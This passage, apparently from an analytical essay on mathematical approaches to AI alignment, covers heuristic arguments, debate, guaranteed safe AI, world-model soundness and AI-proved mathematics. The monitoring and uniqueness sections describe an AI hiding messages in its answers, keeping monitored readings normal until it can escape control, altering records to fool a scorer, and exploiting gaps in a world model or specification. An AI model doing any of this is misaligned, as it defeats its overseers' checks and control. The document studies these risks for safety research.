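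These networks are still at initialisation, however, and training creates exactly the relationships between units that make independence a bad assumption. ARC would need to find those relationships in a trained transformer and keep its estimates accurate through many layers. It would also need a definition of catastrophic behaviour and a realistic description of the inputs the model will receive, because without them even an excellent estimate could be of the wrong thing.

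### Theories of learning and debate

Singular learning theory, which the Japanese mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, studies why training arrives at one solution and not another. Many different settings of a neural network's parameters produce the same behaviour, so the number of parameters is a poor measure of its complexity. Watanabe's theory replaces it with a learning coefficient, λ, which is lower when a larger region of settings works almost equally well. For n training examples, an idealised learner prefers the solution with the smallest value of approximately

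nL + λ log n,

where L is the average error per example.

Suppose a simple solution has an error of 0.011 and a learning coefficient λ of 10, while a complicated one has an error of 0.010 and a λ of 50. The learner will favor the simple solution until it has seen a little over half a million examples, and the complicated one after that. Researchers at the nonprofit Timaeus and elsewhere have estimated learning coefficients during the training of small language models and found stages that correspond to changes in what the models can do.

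To help with a frontier model, the theory would have to let researchers detect when training had replaced honest behaviour with a strategy of appearing honest, even though both received the same score. It would also have to work reliably for training methods that differ from Watanabe's idealised learner.

In her learning-theoretic agenda, Vanessa Kosoy looks for guarantees that hold while an agent is still learning about its environment. These usually limit regret, the difference between how well the agent does and how well it could have done with the best policy. Most such results assume that the agent can recover from any mistake and so can safely try everything, which makes them unsuitable for a critical try.

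In a 2019 paper on delegative reinforcement learning, Kosoy proved a bound without assuming that every mistake is reversible. The agent can hand some decisions to an adviser who avoids irreversible mistakes, and so learns which actions are safe without trying them all. The proof covers only environments with a finite number of states, actions and hypotheses. For a frontier model, somebody would have to show that the trained network satisfies a similar bound in an environment as complex as the real world, and that the adviser is good enough. Kosoy could also try to design a different kind of AI that satisfies the bound, but she would have to make it competitive with trained networks.

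Work on debate uses complexity theory, the study of how much computation different problems require. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AI systems argue about a question in front of a human judge. If the systems disagree about the result of a million-step calculation, the judge asks each for the result at the halfway point, then keeps narrowing the argument to a half in which they disagree. After about twenty rounds, one step is left, which the judge can check. Irving and colleagues proved that with perfect debaters, a judge with limited time could settle a much wider class of questions through debate than by checking a single AI's proof.

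A dishonest debater might instead give an argument so complicated that neither side can find the mistake. In 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras described a form of debate in which the honest side can win with about as much computation as its opponent, as long as the answer isn't too sensitive to small errors in the supporting claims.

For a frontier model, somebody would also have to show that training produces debaters good enough for the theorem to matter, that the judge has no biases they can exploit, and that a model which argues honestly will also act honestly outside debates. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), by Marie Buhl and colleagues, adds the condition that people can tolerate some errors when the model is used. Debate might therefore be very helpful in supervising research before a critical try, but this version of the argument wouldn't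 be enough to justify relying on debate during one.

### Leaving the network unexplained

Tegmark and Omohundro propose extracting a network's algorithm into verified code, after which researchers could discard the network. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities that followed a conference of more than 100 people, lists this among the ways to build AI with guarantees.

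Eric Michaud, Tegmark and colleagues demonstrated the extraction step in 2024. They trained small networks on 62 simple tasks, such as adding binary numbers, and for 32 of the tasks they automatically turned the network into a working Python program. For these tasks it doesn't matter much if the extracted algorithm differs slightly from the network's, because people can verify the program on its own.

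Extracting a program from a network works only for abilities that somebody can write down. Song and colleagues give the example of a physicist who could program a method for steering a rocket but not their own method for recognising their mother. They suggest that this limitation may make a system safer, since the extracted program will have only some of the network's abilities. But much of what makes frontier models useful may be as hard to write down as recognising a face.

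Guaranteed safe AI goes further by checking an AI's outputs against a world model, so the network doesn't have to change. The proof that the AI's proposal keeps a cooling plant below 50 degrees would not get longer even if the AI had a trillion parameters and goals that nobody understands. This fully answers the objection that networks are too large to verify, as long as the AI can affect the world only through outputs that somebody checks.

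However, it doesn't make safety any easier to specify. Song and colleagues say that current models and methods don't allow strong assurances about how frontier systems will behave, although further work may help.

### Which objections hold against which programme

The objection that real AI systems are not ideal agents is a good argument against using agent foundations to predict what a trained model will do. Nobody has yet derived a reliable safety prediction about a frontier model from agent foundations, and Altair agrees that he has no theory ready to apply. The objection is much weaker against the claim that agent foundations research clarifies what people should look for. It doesn't apply to ARC's work or to compact proofs, which start from the network itself.

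The limits of verification are a serious problem for proving things about a whole frontier model. Compact proofs might get past the limit on size, but the results so far are for toy tasks. Heuristic arguments have a better chance of scaling because they don't have to allow for every unlikely combination of errors. But they give only an estimate, which could be badly wrong if the network contains a relationship that nobody has found, as a deceptive model might. They would be more useful for deciding which systems to distrust than for declaring one safe.

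Rice's theorem rules out a method for certifying every possible AI, but it is not a good objection to any of these programmes, because each can restrict itself to particular systems, accept estimates, or refuse to run whatever it can't check. Guaranteed safe AI also avoids the objections about ideal agents and the size of networks, but its proofs matter only if its model of the world is good enough.

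## Whether a world model can support a guarantee

A proof about a world model applies to the real world only if the model is sound, meaning that it covers everything that can happen. The verifier certified a 2-degree rise in the cooling plant, from 47 to 49, because the model allowed disturbances of at most 1 degree. If a heatwave can cause a disturbance of 2 degrees, the plant may reach 51, above its limit of 50. The proof contains no error, so checking it again would not reveal the problem.

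*Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, on the companion website to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, gives a real example. Someone could prove from a computer's circuit diagram that no program can change a certain memory cell without writing to it. But in a "rowhammer" attack, a program changes the cell by rapidly rewriting the cells on either side, which disturbs it electromagnetically, an effect the circuit diagram leaves out. The page answers no to the question in its title, partly because any proof about a superintelligence could fail in the same way.

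Dalrymple and colleagues don't strictly require a world model to be sound. Under their definition, it should cover every future effect that matters to the safety specification, but it has to over-approximate those effects only where feasible. A system could therefore count as guaranteed safe even if nobody had shown its world model to be sound.

### How much a proven bound is worth

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, studied this problem in scientific estimates of catastrophic risk, with the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, as their test case. A report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion is really giving the chance on the assumption that its own argument is sound. The argument may be much more likely than that to contain a flaw. If X means that the catastrophe happens and A means that the argument is sound, then

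P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

The same formula applies to guaranteed safe AI if A means that the world model is sound. If the proven risk is e and the chance that the model is unsound is d, the total risk is at most e + d, because no probability can exceed 1. With a proven risk of one in a million and a 1% chance of an unsound model, the bound is about 1%. Proving a risk of one in a billion instead would lower that bound by only about 0.0001 percentage points.

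The real risk may be much lower than e + d, which is an upper limit. An unsound model of the plant does no harm if the heatwave never comes. In an example from Ord and colleagues, the calculated risk of a catastrophe is one in a billion, the argument behind that figure has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed, the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening. The total risk is just over one in a million, which is still about a thousand times the calculated figure.

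An unsound model is more worrying if the AI wants to cause harm. Such an AI would have reason to look for actions that pass the check only because the model is wrong, such as raising the temperature by 2 degrees just before a heatwave. The chance of disaster given an unsound model could then be close to 1, which would make the total risk close to e + d.

The 1% is only an illustration, and nobody has a good way to measure d. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They treat retraction rates as a lower bound on the rate of serious flaws, since many flawed papers are never retracted.

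Ord and colleagues also separate three things that have to be right: the background theory, the model built from it, and the calculations. For the plant, these are the physics of heat, the formula with its 1-degree limit, and the arithmetic. A machine-checked proof can nearly eliminate mistakes in the calculations, such as a bug they mention in a standard Java search routine that went unnoticed for nine years. But it can't show that the theory or the model is adequate.

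Independent models would help with that. Suppose two teams each build a model with a 1% chance of being unsound, and the plant accepts only proposals that pass in both. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that both models are unsound is 0.01%. But if both teams took the 1-degree limit from the same ten years of mild weather, the second model adds very little protection.

A guarantee also weakens the longer a system is used. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that if a model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a proof that covers n steps justifies a confidence of at least (1 − ε)^n. If ε is one in 10,000, that lower bound is about 90% for 1,000 steps and 37% for 10,000. So advocates of guaranteed safe AI accept the reasoning behind e + d, but disagree with their critics about how small anyone can make d.

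### Dickson's objection: proofs apply to symbols

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson argues that we can prove things about systems of symbols but not about machines in the physical world. Engineers estimate how likely a bridge is to fail but don't claim to guarantee that it won't. He also thinks a proof that a drone could never cause harm would be worth a lot of money, so we should already have examples if such proofs were remotely practical.

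Ammann argues in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a model can be accurate without being exact, for example by giving only an upper limit on a temperature. She adds that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that people working on guaranteed safe AI at least write theirs down where others can check them. This is a good answer to the claim that an imperfect model is useless, but it doesn't show that anyone can find assumptions that are both true and strong enough to prove anything useful.

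Dickson also objects that even a perfect model needs data about the starting state. He thinks that predicting precisely how a new virus will affect someone requires simulating the virus and the whole body over several years. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Scientists at Google spent years mapping about a millionth of a human brain, which produced 1.4 petabytes of data.

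Ammann answers that only exact predictions need complete starting data. If the plant's thermometer can be wrong by half a degree, the verifier can treat a reading of 47 as anything from 46.5 to 47.5 and certify a rise of at most 1.5 degrees. A worse thermometer makes the plant less efficient, but the proof still holds. But this works because somebody knows how wrong the thermometer can be.

Ammann's proposed check on whether a virus can enter human cells would likewise avoid simulating the whole body, but she acknowledges that it would reject some helpful gene therapies. The check also wouldn't cover DNA inserted directly into cells with gene-editing tools, which Dickson lists as another way for a sequence to cause harm. A model that over-approximates one route to harm is still unsound if it leaves out another.

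In the comments on Dickson's essay, Omohundro replies that physicists already have a complete set of laws for everything in ordinary human experience, and that engineers have based their models on those laws. Another commenter disputes this, saying that engineers use different approximations for optical fibres, friction and fluids, choose many of them by observation, and overbuild to suppress effects the approximations miss. The commenter adds that someone who knew only quantum field theory would have no idea how water freezes under pressure. The commenter seems right that complete laws aren't enough. A sound model of a power station would also need a proven limit on the error introduced by each approximation between the particles and the turbines.

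Dalrymple and colleagues have another reply to the objection that the world is too complex to model. They argue that the most worrying scenarios involve an AI that reliably carries out complicated plans, and that if an AI can be that dangerous, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. But a verifier needs a model that is right about every plan it might approve, which is more than the AI needs to make one plan work. The AI's own model may also be stored in its network in a form that nobody can check.

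### What verified systems have guaranteed

Some systems have had formal guarantees for years, but these guarantees usually cover only part of the system. The proofs behind seL4 and the HACMS vehicles, for instance, cover the software and assume that the hardware works.

Dickson's main example is the Perseverance rover's 2021 landing on Mars. By his account, engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a verification tool called PropCheck to guarantee that bugs in the onboard software would not cause a failure. The guarantee did not cover the descent through the atmosphere, or even a short circuit in the computer that ran the software. Dickson reports that about half of all Mars missions have failed, and that one analysis attributes about 20% of the risk to software. Taken at face value, these figures imply that perfect software would reduce the failure rate from 50% to 40%. That reduction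 is well worth having on an expensive mission, but it falls far short of guaranteeing a safe landing.

Formal verification has worked best on software partly because people build computers to behave like the mathematical model of a computer, an advantage that natural systems such as the Martian atmosphere lack. Omohundro would extend this advantage by designing physical systems so that people can verify them, instead of trying to verify existing ones. This is sensible for a lock or a DNA synthesiser, but much less helpful for the people and institutions that a powerful AI would affect, because nobody can redesign them to make them verifiable.

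Even if a machine was designed to be verifiable, a buyer has to know that the proof applies to that particular machine. Dickson points out that a hidden backdoor or a manufacturing defect could make the machine differ from the one the proof describes, and that a user of an online chatbot can't inspect the machine at all. Ammann proposes using cryptography to tie each certificate to a specific system. She accepts that this requires trusting that nobody has tampered with the hardware, so it replaces one assumption with a narrower one.

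### Hatfield-Dodds's objection: the problem has only moved

Hatfield-Dodds likes formal verification and maintains Hypothesis, a software-testing tool with about a million users. But in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he argues that building a world model doesn't solve the safety problem, because "you've just moved it around a bit." Someone still has to convince him that the model matches reality. He would rather researchers spent their time asking directly what might go wrong and why.

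He adds that parts of reality are unknown. Biologists don't know what much of human RNA does, or why some RNA they recently found in the gut assembles itself into rectangles. A sound model of how a new molecule affects people would have to allow for everything those unknown parts might do.

Ammann expects AI assistants to make modelling much faster, for instance by pointing out contradictions in a draft and surprising consequences for experts to consider. This is a reason to expect more and better models, but it doesn't directly answer the complaint that the problem has moved.

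Moving the problem from the AI to a model of the world can make it easier. This is clearly worthwhile for the cooling plant, because weather experts can argue sensibly about whether disturbances ever exceed 1 degree, while nobody can read a trillion parameters and say whether the AI is trustworthy. For an AI that talks to people, it replaces a hard question about the AI with a question about human psychology that may be just as hard.

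In a comment on Ammann's essay, Hatfield-Dodds calls it "risible" to claim that anyone can produce sound over-approximations that aren't vacuous. Soundness alone is easy to achieve. A model in which anything can happen is sound because it leaves nothing out, but no action would pass the check.

### What caution costs

In the plant example, a more cautious model quickly reduces what the verifier can certify. From 47 degrees, the verifier can certify a rise of 2 degrees if the model allows for disturbances of up to 1 degree, but a rise of only 1 if the model allows for disturbances of up to 2. If the model allows for anything larger, the verifier must reject everything. The backup can cool the plant by only 2 degrees per step, so the worst disturbances could raise the temperature at every step even with the backup running, and no state would be provably recoverable. The owners could buy a stronger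 cooling system, but for many risks no equivalent is available.

Probabilities can make a model less pessimistic, but only if somebody can defend them. Engineers with a few years of records may be confident only that the chance of large disturbances is between 0.2% and 3%. Imprecise probability lets them reason with the whole range instead of picking one number. Ammann mentions Kosoy's infra-Bayesian theory as one version. The verifier must prove its bound for the worst case in the range, which is 3%, so owners who accept a 1% risk would have to refuse this action even if its true risk is 0.2%. If the engineers can say only that the chance is between 0 and 1, the probabilities don't make the model any less pessimistic.

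Cautious modelling is especially restrictive when applied to people. If the model allows for an operator deliberately opening the wrong valve, perhaps nothing passes verification. If the model leaves that out, the guarantee depends on staff never doing it.

Ammann wants proofs that a solution is unique, so that an AI can't hide a message in its choice of answer. If a task has 1,000 acceptable answers, the choice can convey about 10 bits. But most useful tasks, such as writing a program or planning deliveries, have many good answers. People could make the answer unique by asking for the cheapest delivery plan and breaking ties alphabetically, but then the AI would have to prove that every cheaper plan fails, which is often far harder than proving that one plan works.

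Uniqueness also limits only the message in each answer. An AI that can decline to answer can still convey up to one bit per question, so 100 questions could carry 100 bits. One commenter on Ammann's essay suggests assuming that people are safe from any message shorter than some number of bits, N, and limiting how often they use the AI. The commenter admits that nobody knows a safe value of N, and that 1,000 hostile bits in a minute may be more dangerous than the same number over a year. This is a very crude world model of human psychology, and its soundness depends entirely on the value chosen for N.

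### Dietterich's objection: open environments

*Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars* argues that if a car's sensors are correct, engineers can prove that the car will do only what a formal set of driving rules allows. The proof also relies on assumptions about other drivers, and it doesn't guarantee that nobody will crash into the car. Ammann quotes a comment in which Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher at Oregon State University, replied that "safety in an open world cannot be proved."

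Dietterich's reason is that a car has to detect when its own perception is unreliable. Engineers can measure how often it misidentifies familiar objects. Recognising that an object is unfamiliar is harder, because the system must represent it differently from every familiar object. If the network represents a new kind of scooter as a pedestrian, no later component will detect the error, and the controller will predict that the scooter moves at walking pace. Dietterich thinks nobody can guarantee that a representation will separate every new thing from the familiar ones. The post's author largely agrees about open worlds but thinks the narrower claim is still worth proving, and later changed the post's title to make clear that the safety depends on assumptions.

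Ammann replies that a specification can forbid certain states instead of describing safety in general. With a backup controller, the verifier only has to check that the system can recover from each action. This is a good way to avoid defining every kind of harm, but it doesn't remove Dietterich's problem. The set of recoverable states comes from a world model too, so a disturbance that the model leaves out can make a supposedly recoverable state unrecoverable.

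Dietterich himself proposes treating safety as ongoing work. In *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?* (2025), he recommends looking for anomalies, near misses and signs that a system has left the conditions it was designed for, and says that design "is never finished". This is probably right for cars. But people can learn from near misses only if they survive them and can still change the design, so this approach is a form of iteration and has the same difficulty with a critical try.

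### Harm that the specification leaves out

A sound world model also doesn't help if the specification permits something terrible. A commenter on Dickson's essay shows that, even when everything involved is software, proving that a program doesn't harm other systems is much harder than proving that it does its own job. People can already prove that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions. But to prove that it never sends a series of ordinary requests that triggers an unknown bug in some database on the internet, they would need the code of every system the program might reach and a definition of damage for each one.

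Ammann would use narrow AI systems to look for gaps in a specification, meaning unwelcome outcomes that it allows. She also thinks a specification that everyone can read has an advantage over giving an AI written principles during training, since it isn't clear how such principles affect its behaviour. Both points are reasonable, but a search for gaps is a kind of test and can't prove that none remain. If s is the chance that an outcome the specification permits is disastrous, the bound on total risk becomes e + d + s.

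### Learned models with measured error

Experts can't write every world model by hand, so some researchers want AI systems to learn them from data. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, review 163 works and conclude that predictive accuracy alone can't establish that such a model is safe to use. Small errors accumulate when a system plans many steps ahead. Planning also makes the errors matter more, even without a hostile AI, because a planner that looks for the best predicted outcome will tend to choose actions whose results the model overestimates.

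A model can also predict its task very well and still leave out a hazard. Two situations may lead to the same reward but differ in whether somebody is standing behind a door, and a model that learned only to predict reward can predict it without distinguishing them. Zou (2026) argues in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* that a model may also fail to capture cause and effect. It may learn that crashes are more common in fog without being able to work out how safety changes as visibility gets worse. She notes that the learned model often leaves out the assumptions and operating limits that a safety argument depends on.

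*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) reports that some recent methods can learn a world model and measure how far it differs from its environment. This would put a number on part of d. Even a small error can add up over a long plan. If the model's probabilities are off by at most 0.1% at each step, a 100-step plan that looks completely safe could still have a risk of up to 10%.

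According to Delgrange, current estimates of a world model's error are conservative and often assume either that the data will stay the same or that the agent has already explored everything. He imagines a warehouse robot that trains mostly in the main corridor and then finds a shortcut. Its model predicts that the shortcut is safe because the robot has never encountered the forklifts that drive there. He wants the verifier to mark such routes as uncertified until the robot has better data, and to keep updating its estimate of the error as the robot learns.

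Delgrange's paper sets out a research vision, and no one has yet built the complete system. One method he hopes to extend keeps every model that fits the data so far and accepts a new policy only if it is an improvement under all of them. This resembles imprecise probability and is similarly cautious, but it needs a lot of data and doesn't yet scale to large environments. Better algorithms also can't fully solve the problem that the error in the forklift route is measurable only after somebody has observed the route. In a warehouse, people can get that data by sending a slow robot or putting up a camera. For an AI that may be able to take control from humanity, the data needed to measure the error could come from the takeover people are trying to prevent.

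### Monitors and backup controllers

Runtime monitors and backup controllers can limit the damage if the model is wrong. Ammann's example is a Google DeepMind table-tennis robot that trained entirely in simulation. The engineers found the soft rubber of the bat hard to model, so they approximated it with three extra springs. The robot could then beat most people, although nobody has proved a limit on the approximation's error. A monitor could compare the ball's actual path with the predicted one and switch to a backup if they differed too much. The robot might lose the point before the switch, but it could continue playing.

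Hatfield-Dodds thinks monitoring is an excellent idea but says it would be pointless if people believed they had a guarantee. This is a fair criticism of the word "guarantee", but monitoring fits a conditional proof quite well. The proof limits the risk if the model is sound, and the monitor can reduce the harm if it isn't. Let m be the chance that the monitor and backup fail to prevent a disaster when the model is unsound. Leaving aside gaps in the specification, the total risk is then at most e + d × m. If d and m are both 1%, the bound falls from about 1% to about 0.01%.

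m stays low only if the monitor detects the deviation and the backup reverses it before the damage is permanent. In the plant that ended up at 51, a thermometer would detect the problem at once. If the pumps suffer no harm below 55, the backup has time to act. But the backup can't guarantee a return to 50, because disturbances of 2 degrees could cancel all of its cooling. If the pumps crack at 51, the alarm comes too late to prevent the damage.

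A safety margin would have helped. If the engineers had set the verifier to keep the plant at or below 49, it would have certified a rise of only 1 degree, and a disturbance of 2 would have taken the plant exactly to 50. But the owners would have to run the plant cooler every day and choose the margin before knowing how large the error was.

Some deviations leave very little time to respond. Wang and colleagues describe a hypothetical robot that loses track of an obstacle hidden from view. It predicts a clear path and sets off, and by the time it detects the obstacle, the delay in its controls prevents it from stopping. Other deviations go undetected because nobody installed the right sensor. For example, a monitor that records only temperature can't detect leaking refrigerant.

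An AI that wants to escape control could make both problems worse. If it knows what the monitor records, it can keep those readings normal until it is ready, then act faster than the backup can respond. It might also alter the records, as some of OpenAI's agents did in small tests to fool an automated scorer. The value of m that engineers measure during accidental faults may therefore be far too low for deliberate ones.

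Monitors and backups help by making failures recoverable, so they help least where the premise of a single critical try is true. They may still catch an AI before it gains enough power to prevent correction, and each failure caught that early gives people another chance to repair the model. When nobody can reverse a failure, m is close to 1 and the bound returns to e + d. People would then have to make d small before switching the system on, without the evidence a failure would have given them.

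## Whether theory can arrive in time

Theorists may find good concepts and sound world models and still finish too late. This is an objection to premise 4 of the argument for theory, that an adequate theory will exist before the critical try. MIRI gave up that premise in 2024, at least for the present pace of AI development.

AI progress can bring forward both the date when an adequate theory is ready and the date of the critical try. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the theory needs 30 more years of work at today's speed and the critical try is ten years away. If AI assistants make the research five times as fast for the last five years, theorists will do 5 + 25 = 30 years' worth of work and finish just in time. But if the same progress also brings the critical try forward by one year, they will have done only 5 + 20 = 25 years' worth by then.

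### When the critical try might come

The AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's group, mainly forecasts stages in the automation of AI research, such as an AI that could take over all the coding at a leading company. An important input is the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In their *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead estimated that this length doubles every 4 to 4.5 months. At that rate, it grows six to eight times as long each year, and AI would take about two and a half years to go from tasks of two working days to tasks of a working year, though the trend may not last that long.

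The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), reports much later dates. In its April and May 2026 survey, the median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. Assuming it does, the experts' median date was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. Someone who held both of the experts' median views would put the chance of this agreement by 2050 at 40%. But the institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

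Part of the gap comes from different definitions. The institute's panel had to imagine an AI better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. An AI that wrote all of a company's code but was a mediocre lawyer would reach the AI Futures Project's coding milestone without meeting the institute's definition.

Neither milestone is the critical try. An AI might gain a decisive strategic advantage through hacking and persuasion without being good at accountancy. Or it might outdo nearly everybody at office work and still be unable to take control, because people had contained it well or had strong defences. The date of the critical try depends on the rest of the world as well as on the AI, so forecasts of capability alone cannot predict it. Reading "2050" as 24 years for theory is probably too optimistic, since the institute's definition requires more than a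 takeover would seem to need.

### How far theory has to go

There is no comparable forecast for theory, mainly because nobody has a list of the remaining problems. Solving one can reveal another. For example, indifference removed the agent's reason to fight over the shutdown button, but researchers then noticed that it also removed the agent's reason to keep the button working. A result can also be a real advance without bringing a usable theory much closer, as logical induction arguably was. How much theory is enough depends on its purpose, since becoming less confused about agents requires much less than predicting what a trained network will do.

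Proponents can say what progress would look like in particular areas:

- Altair wants a theory of agents that makes testable predictions about current systems.
- ARC wants to estimate a trained network's behaviour from its structure at least as efficiently as by sampling.
- Dalrymple and colleagues have their scales for world models, specifications and verifiers.
- Soares wants concepts that stop people talking nonsense about optimisation, though he admits that outsiders can hardly judge whether he is getting them.

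Each of these could be a sign of progress, but none shows how much work remains. A very crude rule is that an effort that has lasted twelve years has an even chance of lasting another twelve. MIRI announced its agenda in 2014, so the rule gives even odds of success by 2038. This estimate assumes that the effort will eventually succeed, and it doesn't account for help from AI, which could now be considerable.

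### What AI has done in mathematics

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, with claimed solutions to or progress on hundreds of open problems. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, OpenAI had posed the model roughly 4,000 problems, and the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. The manuscripts fall into 372 families, since a result may come with consequences or alternative proofs. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that nearly every result came from a single agent answering a single prompt.

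Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results come with a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical argument. If each family has one main result, about 156 results have such a proof and 216 do not.

Human readers have to find any errors in the unchecked results. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew the three because one had a sign error and the other two relied on that one. OpenAI also revised fourteen other manuscripts. None of the three withdrawn papers had a Lean proof, according to thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but thinks some proofs will contain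 errors, possibly serious ones. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that the number theorist Kevin Buzzard looked at thirty manuscripts in his field and found only seven relevant and only one formally verified.

On 26 October, OpenAI announced three more results. It released the model's work on two of them, a proof of the Kakeya conjecture in geometry and a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns how fast any algorithm can solve a certain kind of problem. The third is a 1,147-page proof that Yang–Mills theory, part of the foundations of physics, exists in a mathematically rigorous sense. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), OpenAI is keeping this proof private while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. The committee wants to be convinced that the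 proof is correct before releasing it, and until then other mathematicians can't check it.

OpenAI chose what to publish, and Sutherland has asked it to also publish the problems that its model failed to solve. The research organisation Epoch AI avoids this selection effect by fixing the problems beforehand. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes a benchmark, released in September, of 68 problems that Thomas Bloom chose from 652 open ones associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, based on their interest and difficulty. An AI has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra, one of five AIs tested, scored 3%, or about two problems.

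Despite Astra's low score, a page that Epoch AI (2026) updated at the end of October lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved, a quarter of the total in about two months. This count includes solutions by anyone, with or without AI and on any budget, so it isn't a new score for Astra. But it shows how quickly a list of hard, precisely stated problems can now shrink.

Much of alignment theory could use this sort of help. Once Neyman had written down his conjecture about circuits that scramble strings of bits, it was a mathematical problem like any other. Whether some class of agents can meet all five shutdown conditions is also a mathematical problem. If theorem proving had been the main bottleneck, there would now be good reason to expect much faster progress.

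### Proving, stating and describing

A useful theorem about safety requires work beyond its proof. In the cooling plant, the verifier proved that a 2-degree rise from 47 could not take the plant above 50. The table separates that proof from the other work behind the guarantee.

| Task | In the cooling plant | What a machine can check |
|---|---|---|
| Proving a stated theorem | If disturbances never exceed 1 degree, the temperature stays at or below 50 | Every step of the proof |
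| Choosing the right statement | Deciding that staying at or below 50 degrees is what safety requires | Whether the statement is well formed and consistent, and how it applies to examples people supply |
| Establishing that the statement describes the real system | Finding out whether disturbances ever exceed 1 degree | Whether measurements so far fit the model |

The statement chosen for proof can be the wrong one even when everything involved is software. Suppose somebody wants a verified sorting program and specifies only that the output must be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and Lean would accept a proof of that. The specification should also have required the output to contain the same items as the input. An AI that writes both the program and the specification can make its own task easier by leaving out a requirement, perhaps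 by accident.

In Epoch's benchmark, people choose the problems, and the Lean statements exist before the AI starts. OpenAI's results often need an extra check. SiliconANGLE (2026) noted of an earlier batch of ten that a mathematician still has to confirm that each formal statement matches the open problem. Infobae reports that several mathematicians suspect OpenAI's model posed some of the October questions itself, because they were so specific or so contrary to expert opinion. OpenAI did not answer a question about this. If the mathematicians are right, AI has begun to choose statements as well as prove them, though a new question that AI can answer may not be one that anyone needs answered.

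Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, use a simple example to show that Lean doesn't check whether a formal proof matches the argument it was translated from. They asked GPT-6 Astra to translate a bad proof of a true theorem, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The bad proof rewrites the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because at x = 0 it gives −1 instead of 1. Astra corrected the mistake without saying so and returned a correct Lean proof. Anyone who looked only at whether Lean accepted the proof would have thought the original argument was sound.

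They found similar mismatches in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. OpenAI announced the proof in September, and Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that the model took about 88 hours to produce it and another 17 to formalise and verify it. One lemma in the written paper bounds a function's derivatives using four further derivatives of another function. The Lean version needs five, so it is weaker. A bound involving the fluid's pressure also has a different form and a different argument in Lean.

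Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the written proof is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. So mathematicians have good reason to believe the theorem, but they can't rely on Lean to confirm that the paper's proof is correct.

Lean may have checked a different argument from the one that explains why an alignment method works. This is hardly a problem for guaranteed safe AI, because a verifier needs only a valid proof of the right statement. It matters more to anyone who wants to understand why the method works.

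Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no algorithm can resolve the ambiguities in every mathematical text, and that doing so is harder than deciding whether an arbitrary program will stop. Like Rice's theorem, this rules out a method that works for every text. A mathematician can still compare a particular definition with its translation, and a safety specification is usually much shorter than the proof that a system satisfies it.

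### Whether modelling is the bottleneck

Dickson anticipated much of this in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. He accepts that better AI will help with proofs but argues that many of the greatest difficulties come earlier, when people build the model and write the specification. If that work needs a superintelligence, he says, the help will come "too late".

If proving theorems accounts for 30% of the work in the earlier example of a theory that needs 30 years, an AI that proved everything instantly would save nine years and leave 21 years of modelling and specification. AI would also have to double the speed of that remaining work to bring the total down to about ten years.

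Ammann agrees, in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, that people would have to produce formal models and specifications much faster than they have in the past. She proposes training narrow AI systems to be very good at a formal modelling language and having them help human experts, much as coding assistants help programmers. They could draft part of a model on request, suggest changes to an existing one, or search the scientific literature for hypotheses that the model should allow for. She doesn't want to automate the modelling completely, because the AI's mistakes or deliberate deceptions could then end up in the model, and she thinks people should be able to audit the result.

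She also rejects the idea that AI good enough to help must already be dangerous, since the skills needed are similar to ones AI systems had when she wrote. Her examples were coding assistants and WorldCoder, an AI agent that writes its model of an environment as computer code. She reported that success rates on miniF2F, a set of formalised competition problems, had risen from 26% to 63% in a year.

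Ammann has turned out to be right about proofs, probably sooner than she expected. In under two years, the field has gone from competition problems to research mathematics. ARIA's 2025 decision not to fund its own machine-learning work is consistent with this, since Dalrymple expected the leading developers to supply the capability anyway.

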